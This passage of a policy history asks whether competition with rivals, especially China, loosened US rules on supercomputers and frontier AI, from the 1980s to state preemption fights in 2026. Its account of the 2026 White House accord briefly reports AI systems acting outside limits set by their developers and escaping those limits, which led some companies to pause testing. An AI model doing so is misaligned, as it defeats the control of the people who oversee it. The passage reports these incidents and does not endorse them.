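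Congress kept the relief after the Japanese threat faded. In June 1993, a year after the main project ended, it extended the Act to joint production, and the law is now called the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. Clinton (1993), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, justified the extension by citing the rising cost of new products and the need to bring them to market quickly. Japan's project probably added urgency to a change that business already wanted.

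### The Earth Simulator and the law of 2004

In spring 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator became the world's fastest computer. NEC had built it in Yokohama to model the climate and the Earth's interior. It reached 35.9 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) on the test used for the TOP500 ranking, about five times the score of the previous leader, an American machine for simulating nuclear weapons. Jack Dongarra, who helped compile the ranking, called the machine "Computenik" and compared the shock to that of Sputnik.

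This time Japan's lead was real, at least on the TOP500's measure and for the kinds of science the machine suited. Japan had been working on the machine openly since 1997, but American officials reacted much more to the finished computer and its ranking than to the plan. With the Fifth Generation, they had reacted much more to the plan.

Congress responded with the Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act, which President Bush signed on November 30, 2004. The Act required the department to run a research programme and build "leadership" computers, which the law defined as among the most advanced in the world. It authorised $165 million over three years and did not remove any existing legal duties.

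Supporters of the law openly cited the Earth Simulator, but other explanations are also plausible. American scientists had complained for years that the government bought machines designed for business and weapons work. The bill's sponsor in the House, Judy Biggert of Illinois, had Argonne National Laboratory in her district, and Argonne stood to gain from more spending on scientific computing. The law came after the United States had already taken first place with IBM's Blue Gene/L, earlier in November 2004. IBM and the Energy Department had agreed to develop that machine in 2001, before the Earth Simulator was running.

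### Tianhe and the refusal of chips

China first took the top place in November 2010 with Tianhe-1A, a Tianjin machine with American processors from Intel and Nvidia. In his State of the Union address two months later, President Obama mentioned that China had the world's fastest computer and called for more research spending in "our generation's Sputnik moment". In the same speech he announced a review of regulations that burdened business, which he presented as a way to help growth, not as an answer to China. He also defended rules that protect the public.

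Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, took first place in June 2013 with 33.9 petaflops (thousands of teraflops), nearly twice the score of the best American machine. It too ran on Intel chips. In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel it would need a licence to supply more of them for Chinese supercomputers. Intel applied, and the department refused. In February 2015 the department added the university that had developed the Tianhe machines and three Chinese national supercomputing centres to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations.

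The Commerce Department named the two Tianhe computers in its notice, so the link to a rival's machine is unusually clear. Its stated reason, however, was that China was believed to be using them for work on nuclear explosives. The United States had earlier allowed the sale of chips for both machines, so the change could reflect either new evidence about their use or discomfort at losing first place. Tianhe-2 kept first place after the refusal until June 2016, when Sunway TaihuLight, another Chinese machine, overtook it with processors designed in China.

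On July 29, 2015, Obama created the National Strategic Computing Initiative by executive order. Its main target was a computer about 100 times as powerful as the 10-petaflop machines then in use. He also asked agencies to prepare for the limits of existing chip technology, a problem that American laboratories would have faced without any foreign competitor. The order does not mention China. Tianhe-2 may have influenced the initiative, but the evidence for this is weaker than for its influence on the export refusal.

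### Whether there was a safety rule to loosen

In these episodes, the evidence that a rival's computers affect policy is strongest for budgets. Export controls changed in only one of the three cases, where they became stricter. Competition law also changed once, for reasons that mostly predated the rival's project. The episodes offer little evidence about whether a rival's computers affect safety rules, because the United States had almost none that a faster foreign computer could have given it a reason to drop.

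In 1984, 2004 and 2015, no US federal law required the developers of AI models to register them or test them for serious risks. The closest thing to a safety debate in the 1980s was about weapons. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility opposed DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, partly because the group feared autonomous weapons. DARPA acknowledged in its plan that commanders worried about how such systems would behave as peace turned to war. Roland and Shiman found that the group's opposition raised DARPA's credibility in the Pentagon, so it may have helped the programme. By the time of Tianhe-2, an internal Pentagon directive of November 2012 required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Pentagon kept the directive in force after China took the lead.

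Safety standards did exist for software in particular products. The aviation industry published DO-178, its first standard for aircraft software, in 1982 and revised it in 1985, 1992 and 2011, generally making it more detailed. Slower approval of flight software does not delay a national supercomputer, so people had little reason to argue that the standard would set their country back in the supercomputer race.

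Siting rules are a slightly better test. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act had required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, including new buildings at government laboratories. Neither the 2004 law nor the 2015 order waived that requirement for supercomputers. There was little pressure to waive it, because the machines were small enough for existing sites and their power supplies. Tianhe-2 drew about 18 megawatts, roughly a tenth of the power of Huawei's current data centre at Horinger.

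## United States: federal rules on frontier models, 2023 to 2026

The first federal rule on frontier models required companies to report large training runs and large computing clusters. President Biden ordered it in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In 2026, as models became better at breaking into computer systems, the Trump administration brought back some oversight on a voluntary basis. American politicians talked about China throughout this period, so it is hard to tell when China influenced the rules.

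### What the 2023 order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to demand two kinds of report. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

Developers of "dual-use foundation models" had to make the first kind. The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. Developers had to report:

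- what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the process from attackers
- who held the finished model's parameters, and how they guarded them
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done to make it safer.

The second kind of report covered AI supercomputers. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to disclose its existence, location and total computing power.

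Until the department wrote its own definitions, these thresholds applied:

| | Threshold for reporting |
|---|---|
| Most AI models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Clusters in a single data centre | Theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second |

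A cluster at the 100-exaflop threshold, running at peak speed, would take nearly 12 days to train a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters run well below their peak, so a month is more likely. Few developers were working at that scale in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took about a fifth as many operations. But the duty also covered planned training, so it could apply to a company that was only preparing a bigger model.

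The order didn't specify the precision of the operations. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits and half as many at 16, so reaching the cluster threshold would take about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits or 100,000 at 16. A cluster of 81,000 H100s, the equivalent of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, would reach the threshold at 8 bits but not at 16.

These duties were light because the reporting section gave the government no power to stop a release. A company whose model had done badly in its tests could report the results and release it anyway. The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Such reports could have helped the government see some of what rivals were doing with American chips.

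### The repeal and the week around it

In December 2023, less than two months after Biden signed the order, Trump promised at a rally in Iowa to cancel it "on Day One" and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans (Lovelace, 2024). In July 2024 the Republican Party put the repeal in its platform, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

Trump kept the promise with *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order, 59th on the list. In the opening section, Trump justifies the revocations by attacking diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", blaming the last for inflation and excessive regulation. The section does not mention AI or a foreign rival.

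The other events of that month followed within a week:

- **January 20:** DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests. Trump repealed Biden's order on the same day.
- **January 21:** Trump announced Stargate, a private venture to build AI data centres in the United States.
- **January 23:** Trump signed a second order on AI, which told agencies to find and undo what they had done under Biden's.
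- **January 27:** Investors took fright at DeepSeek, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

The DeepSeek shock could not have caused the repeal, because it came a week later. R1 was released on the day of the repeal, but Trump had made his promise 13 months before. The public announcement of Stargate also came too late to be a cause. Officials presumably knew about the venture in advance, but the promise predated that too. These dates don't show whether a general fear of China, which long predated 2023, motivated the promise, or whether DeepSeek affected what the government did next.

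R1 would in any case have been a poor argument against the reporting duty, because an American company could have trained the same model without crossing the threshold in Biden's order. DeepSeek said that the model underlying R1 used 37 billion parameters for each token (a fragment of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

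### "Dominance", with and without China

*Executive Order 14179* (January 23, 2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", but it names no other country. In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the White House said Trump had revoked Biden's order because he had promised to and because its requirements threatened American technological leadership.

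The order also gave officials 180 days to write a plan, which the White House published as *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Its introduction describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance". Trump's preamble, quoted in Carvao (2025), refers to unnamed "global competitors", but Axios (2025) read the plan as a way to beat China by letting industry move as fast as it wants.

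The plan's full text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), tells the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The plan also argues that companies must be free of red tape if the country is to keep its lead. It asks agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and past orders for the same problem. It defends the repeal of Biden's order by saying that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which concedes that the worry was less about the existing duties than about what might follow them.

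DeepSeek could have influenced this plan. Two of the plan's recommendations, testing Chinese models and supporting open-weight models, look like a response to it. The plan says open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify as they can R1, have "geostrategic value". Neither recommendation loosens a safety rule. Trump had set a deregulatory course before the DeepSeek shock, so DeepSeek probably strengthened the argument for the plan's deregulatory recommendations but was not their source.

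Besides measures to speed up AI development, the plan calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for the intelligence agencies to collect and share information on foreign frontier projects. Good intelligence could keep a government from overreacting to a foreign announcement, but it could also confirm that a rival is close.

### Stargate: announced, funded and built

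Stargate brought together OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. It was to start with data centres and power supplies in Texas, and the partners expected to invest $100 billion at first and up to $500 billion in all, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News (2025). Trump described the upper figure as a minimum, saying the venture would invest "$500 billion at least" and create over 100,000 jobs almost immediately, in remarks quoted by Just Security.

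None of the $500 billion was federal money, so Stargate counts as state-backed only because the president announced it as a national project. The partners intended to invest that sum over the next four years and had not already raised it. Builders had already started work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in mid-2024, under Biden. Part of it was running by September 2025.

At the announcement, Trump said, "This is the money that normally would have gone to China or other ..." according to NTD's *Trump Announces $500 Billion Investment to Build AI Infrastructure*. He was describing China as a competitor for investment, not as the owner of a machine that the United States had to match.

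### The Genesis Mission: mostly existing machines

*Executive Order 14363*, which Trump signed on November 24, 2025, launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project. It refers to "a race for global technology dominance" but names no rival. The Energy Department is to link supercomputers, cloud computing, federal scientific data and automated laboratories into one platform, then use it to train scientific models and AI agents that test hypotheses.

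Most of the equipment for the Genesis Mission was already in the Department of Energy's laboratories. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), acknowledges that the data and computing technology "already exist" there. The department's statement, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), promises to use 17 laboratories and about 40,000 staff to double the productivity of American science within a decade, but gives no budget. The nine new supercomputers were announced separately in October 2025, the month before the mission was launched.

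The order's deadlines were modest for a project likened to the Manhattan Project. The department had 90 days to list the computers it could use, and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to "seek to demonstrate" the platform on at least one scientific problem. The demonstration also depended on Congress providing the money.

Neither project removed a model rule. The Genesis order added requirements for outside partners, who must pass vetting and meet cybersecurity and export-control standards. The department described the mission as building on the January order that had removed Biden's policies, so in this case the government loosened the rules before starting its computing project.

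### Why Trump repealed Biden's order

The five questions give a fairly clear answer for the 2025 repeal. First, none of the Iowa promise, the Republican platform's passage on AI or the repealing order mentions a rival's supercomputer.

The repealed rule required reporting, which hardly delays a company's next model. The repeal also cancelled the instruction to track foreign customers of American cloud companies, an instruction that a president worried mainly about China would have had reason to keep.

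Critics of Biden's order warned early on that it endangered American dominance over rivals like China, the Washington Examiner reported in 2024. The Republicans who wrote the platform could therefore have used this argument, but they left it out of their passage on AI. Diplomacy can't explain the omission, because elsewhere the platform promises to revoke China's favourable trade status and stop it from buying American property. The omission is therefore stronger evidence than silence about a rival usually is.

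Democrats also named China but drew the opposite conclusion about regulation. Kamala Harris told her party's convention in 2024 that "America, not China" would win the competition for the 21st century, while the party's platform called for rules on new technology, according to GZERO Media. On January 14, 2025, Biden signed *Executive Order 14141* (2025), which promoted AI data centres in the United States partly to keep powerful systems from adversaries. He left in force the reporting requirements he had imposed earlier, but Trump repealed them six days later, on his first day in office.

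There are other strong explanations for the repeal: a campaign promise, a general dislike of regulation, a belief that the order imposed left-wing ideas, and a wish to undo Biden's work. Trump revoked 77 other Biden measures on the same day. Competition with China made the repeal easier to defend, and some of Trump's advisers may have sincerely believed the argument, but Trump would very probably have repealed the order without it.

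### The review order of June 2026

Sixteen months later, the same administration wanted to examine frontier models before their release because the models' capabilities had changed. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the new policy followed reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale.

Trump planned to sign an order on May 21, 2026, but called it off after technology executives had gathered at the White House. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS News. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reported that Trump changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

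He signed a new version, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on June 2. It works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners.
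4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, so that operators of critical systems, such as banks or utilities, can find and repair their weaknesses early.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new ones. This is weaker than the ban Defense One (2026) described, because Congress could still authorise such requirements.

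Defense One also reported that the signed order gave the government less oversight than the version Trump had dropped. An earlier outline had asked for 90 days of access, but the May 21 text may not have kept that number. PBS News reported that it was at first unclear how much the signed order differed from the May version. The May version was apparently voluntary as well, so Trump softened a request to companies and removed no existing duty.

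### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term where the law allows.) The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

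- monitoring of its models during training and use, for risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems on their own
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to develop common standards, but the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can choose its own auditor and tests, and the public has no guarantee of seeing the results.

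Safety incidents came before this agreement too. AI systems had acted outside the limits their developers set, and some companies had paused testing as a result, according to Calea Europeană's *Marile companii americane din domeniul AI au semnat la Casa Albă* (2026), a Romanian report that draws on CNN. Trump called the agreement morally binding and praised the companies for policing themselves. He also cited competition with China as a reason not to slow down.

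Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police. The vice president presented this as a choice, and praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), saw the accord as a step away from the June order, since it relies on the companies and not on government reviewers. In other respects it goes further than the June order, because it covers more kinds of risk and continues after a model's release:

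| | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Above a classified level of cyber ability | The companies' frontier models |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking |
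| What companies do | Report training plans, security and test results | Offer up to 30 days' access | Monitor models and use an outside auditor |
| Who sees the results | Federal government | Federal government | The company's board |

According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Bills in Congress and state laws were already moving in that direction.

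On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, its stated purpose is to ensure that the United States continues to lead the world, but it must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027. It is to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. It has no announced power to make rules, so any effect on safety will depend on its recommendations.

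### Talks with China

Earlier in September, Xi Jinping had spent three days in Washington. The two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI planned for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. One government could use such a channel, for example, to warn the other that an AI system has attacked a foreign network by accident, before the other mistakes the attack for a deliberate one.

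Trump ruled out cooperation beyond the exchange of warnings he had just agreed to. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he "would rather not integrate", arguing that a leading country doesn't open up its technology to others.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).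 The Chinese state agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

Little of this was written down. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China's official summary promised greater cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that Bessent's military agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their official summaries. Bessent's version would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but either side could later deny having accepted it.

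The talks also didn't change the contest over chips. The United States had tightened its export controls three days earlier, and China's summary didn't mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump suggested in an interview that week that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. His administration was trying to preserve the American lead partly by holding China back, which doesn't require loosening domestic safety rules.

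### What moved policy in 2026

Two changes in 2026 need separate explanations: the government's return to oversight, and the weakening of the June order before Trump signed it.

Rivalry with China explains little of the return of federal oversight. It came after models had learned to exploit software flaws and AI systems had escaped their developers' limits. Some of the concern was about foreign attackers, and the June order mentions theft by adversaries. But the models the government wanted to examine were American, and the same problem would have arisen if China had no AI industry.

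The weakening of the June order is the best evidence so far that the race argument influenced federal policy. In Iowa and in the 2024 platform, Republicans had attacked Biden's order without mentioning China. When the president rejected a draft in May 2026, he named China as a reason that same day, and the version he signed twelve days later gave the government less than the draft had. This is the sequence one would expect if the race argument had influenced his decision.

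Trump's remark was about an American lead that he considered large, and he did not point to any new Chinese supercomputer. LineShine took first place on the TOP500 only later in June. If the race argument did soften the order, an existing belief about China was enough, without the announcement of a new machine.

By Trump's own figures, China is also a weak reason to care about the length of the review. If the United States was at least a year ahead, as he claimed in September, a 90-day review would use up at most a quarter of the lead and a 30-day review about a twelfth. Those fractions assume that all American AI work stops during the review, but a developer can work on its next model while officials examine the last one. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win, whereas Trump treated precautions as a threat to the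 lead.

A month matters much more between American companies, which may be only weeks apart. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that submits its model and waits for the review could see a competitor that stayed out release first. That gives the industry a strong reason to want a short review whatever China is doing, and the reported calls from Sacks and other technology leaders fit this explanation well. The two explanations may overlap, since the callers had good reason to use the argument about China to persuade a president who cares about it.

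Fear of losing the lead therefore probably helped soften the June order, but there is no good way to separate its effect from that of lobbying by companies that wanted the same result. That fear wasn't strong enough to stop the order or to prevent a September accord that asked companies for outside audits.

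## United States: the attempt to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, which left the states as the main source of binding rules on American AI developers. Republicans in Congress, and then the White House, tried to override those rules, often arguing that they would hurt the United States in a race with foreign rivals. By December 4, 2026, they had not overridden any state AI law, but New York and Colorado had weakened their own.

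### Why the rules are in the states

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws the statute overrides, or a court can infer preemption, for instance when a company can't obey both the federal and the state law. A federal agency can override state law only with powers that Congress has given it.

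States have a general power to legislate for public safety, and Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills by July 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, put the number pending in March at 726. Far fewer bills become law. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, many of them on narrower matters such as deepfakes.

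Only a few states have laws aimed at frontier models. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut's law mainly covers whistleblowers and risk reporting inside companies.

### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

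- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

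California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets no minimum level of safety and gives the state no power to stop a model's release, so it causes little delay. It also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a state-backed public computing cluster for AI, if the state budget pays for it.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model in the state if the model posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing it with California's text almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators negotiated the return of a few stronger provisions. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, as CIO Dive noted, and a new state office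 can add transparency rules.

The dropped ban on risky releases was probably the only provision in either state that could have delayed a frontier model for long. Hochul gave no public reason for the change. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) suggests she probably expected industry to resist California's version less. Federal pressure may also have contributed, since she reached her deal with legislators in December 2025, the month Trump issued an order against state AI laws.

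### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025 the House passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. But under the Senate's Byrd rule, such a bill can't include provisions that have little to do with the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore made compliance with the moratorium a condition of receiving certain federal broadband funds, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported.

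The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, argued that heavy state regulation would help China win the AI race. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, according to EPIC, a privacy group. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Cruz voted to remove the measure. But enough Republicans were unpersuaded by the AI race argument to defeat it. Some cared more about particular state laws. Marsha Blackburn, who proposed the removal, represents Tennessee, where a law protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

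### Executive Order 14365

Another attempt in Congress failed later in 2025, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", without naming them, and adds that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win.

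The order also objects to state laws on three grounds unrelated to competition with a rival: fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some states force "ideological bias" into models; and some regulate beyond their borders. It singles out only Colorado's law.

A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on indirect pressure:

1. The attorney general sets up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
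2. The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
3. Other agencies consider whether to attach similar conditions to their grants.
4. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws on AI outputs.
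6. White House advisers draft a law for Congress.

The broadband condition revived the Senate committee's idea from June, but without a vote in Congress. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, replied that the U.S. president has no authority to ban state AI regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Phillips-Robins and Singer also doubted that the FCC has the power to override state AI laws, and they expected the administration to achieve little without Congress.

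A leaked draft of the order had used SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the final version left it out. Phillips-Robins and Singer took this as a sign that laws like SB 53 were no longer the main target.

### The March framework and the FTC's theory

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework for Congress that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump had promised in the December order that a well-designed framework would ensure that the United States "wins the AI race". Broadband Breakfast reported that EPIC called the published framework light on protection and heavy on promoting dangerous AI.

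The FTC published its proposed policy statement on July 1, almost four months after the deadline in Trump's order. The statement relies on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. As Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains, the FTC considers it deceptive for a company to secretly steer a model's answers towards an ideological goal instead of what users asked for. A state law that forces a company to do this would therefore conflict with federal law, which would override it.

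Suppose a bank's model predicts which borrowers will default, and a state law requires the bank to adjust the predictions because they disadvantage one ethnic group. Under the FTC's theory, the adjusted predictions could be deceptive and the state's requirement void. Supporters of the state law would answer that the original predictions may be biased, and that a bank that openly follows a public law is not deceiving anyone.

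The FTC used Colorado's law as its example and accused the state of pursuing "ideological objectives". States Newsroom's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) likewise described the proposal as part of a campaign against laws the administration considers biased. Competition with China was not the stated ground. Colorado had repealed the law seven weeks earlier.

EFF (2026), a digital rights organisation, objected in joint comments with other groups that the FTC can't displace state laws that Congress has left in place, and that judging the accuracy of AI outputs would violate the First Amendment. EPIC (2026) argued that the agency hadn't shown how obeying a state law could be deceptive. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

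### Colorado's rewrite

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first broad state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and many users also had to assess their systems every year.

The law never took effect. When Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and invited legislators to revise it. Thierer's *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* quotes that warning alongside a forecast of over 30,000 lost jobs. Polis also supported the federal moratorium, although the state's attorney general opposed it. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start date to June 30, 2026.

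The federal government entered the dispute late. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado, arguing that the law forced developers to build the state's opinions into their products. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side through the new task force. On April 27, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement, but only after the state's attorney general had agreed because a rewrite of the law was coming, LexBlog reported.

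Polis signed the replacement on May 14. It removed the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) found that the bill also dropped the bias audits and a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged. From January 1, 2027, companies will instead have to keep records and tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. A lender in Denver will have to disclose that software helped reject an applicant, but this law won't require it to check whether the software rejects older applicants unfairly. Ordinary discrimination law will still apply.

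Local business pressure explains most of the change. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation in which technology companies warned that the original law would drive business to other American states. The governor had wanted a revision for two years, and the legislature had already delayed the law once, before Trump issued his order.

Federal pressure probably affected the timing and some of the content of Colorado's new law, since the law left out many of the provisions challenged in court. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists Trump's campaign among the signs of a wider worry about overregulation that led to the rewrite. It also cites the European Union's agreement to delay parts of its AI Act, but negotiators reached that agreement in May 2026, too late to have started Colorado's revision.

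Competition with China could have influenced Colorado only indirectly. Trump used the AI race with China to justify the order. The order created the task force, which then joined a lawsuit over free speech and equal treatment. Auditing hiring software also barely affects how fast a company can train a frontier model, so a rival's progress would have been a poor reason to drop the audit.

### Congress moves from a ceiling to a floor

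Federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place. If Congress required incident reports within ten days, a ceiling would override both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline, while a floor would override only California's.

The first serious proposal of 2026 would have barred state laws on AI development for three years. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4 (Roll Call, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws so broadly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, later objected to the three-year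 term because "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of its Republican sponsors, used the race argument, usually made against regulation, to support guardrails. She said in a statement from Trahan's office that the country needed both innovation and guardrails "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

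Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and on November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption". Obernolte has not signed on to it. Two other proposals followed within about two weeks, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three on December 4. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

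| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Stage | Rewrite of a July bill | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Binding safety standards and, if regulators choose, limits on how fast capabilities grow |

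The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after passage. A floor also leaves the problem of deciding which law is more protective. For example, New York has the shorter reporting deadline, but California's frontier law has stronger protection for whistleblowers.

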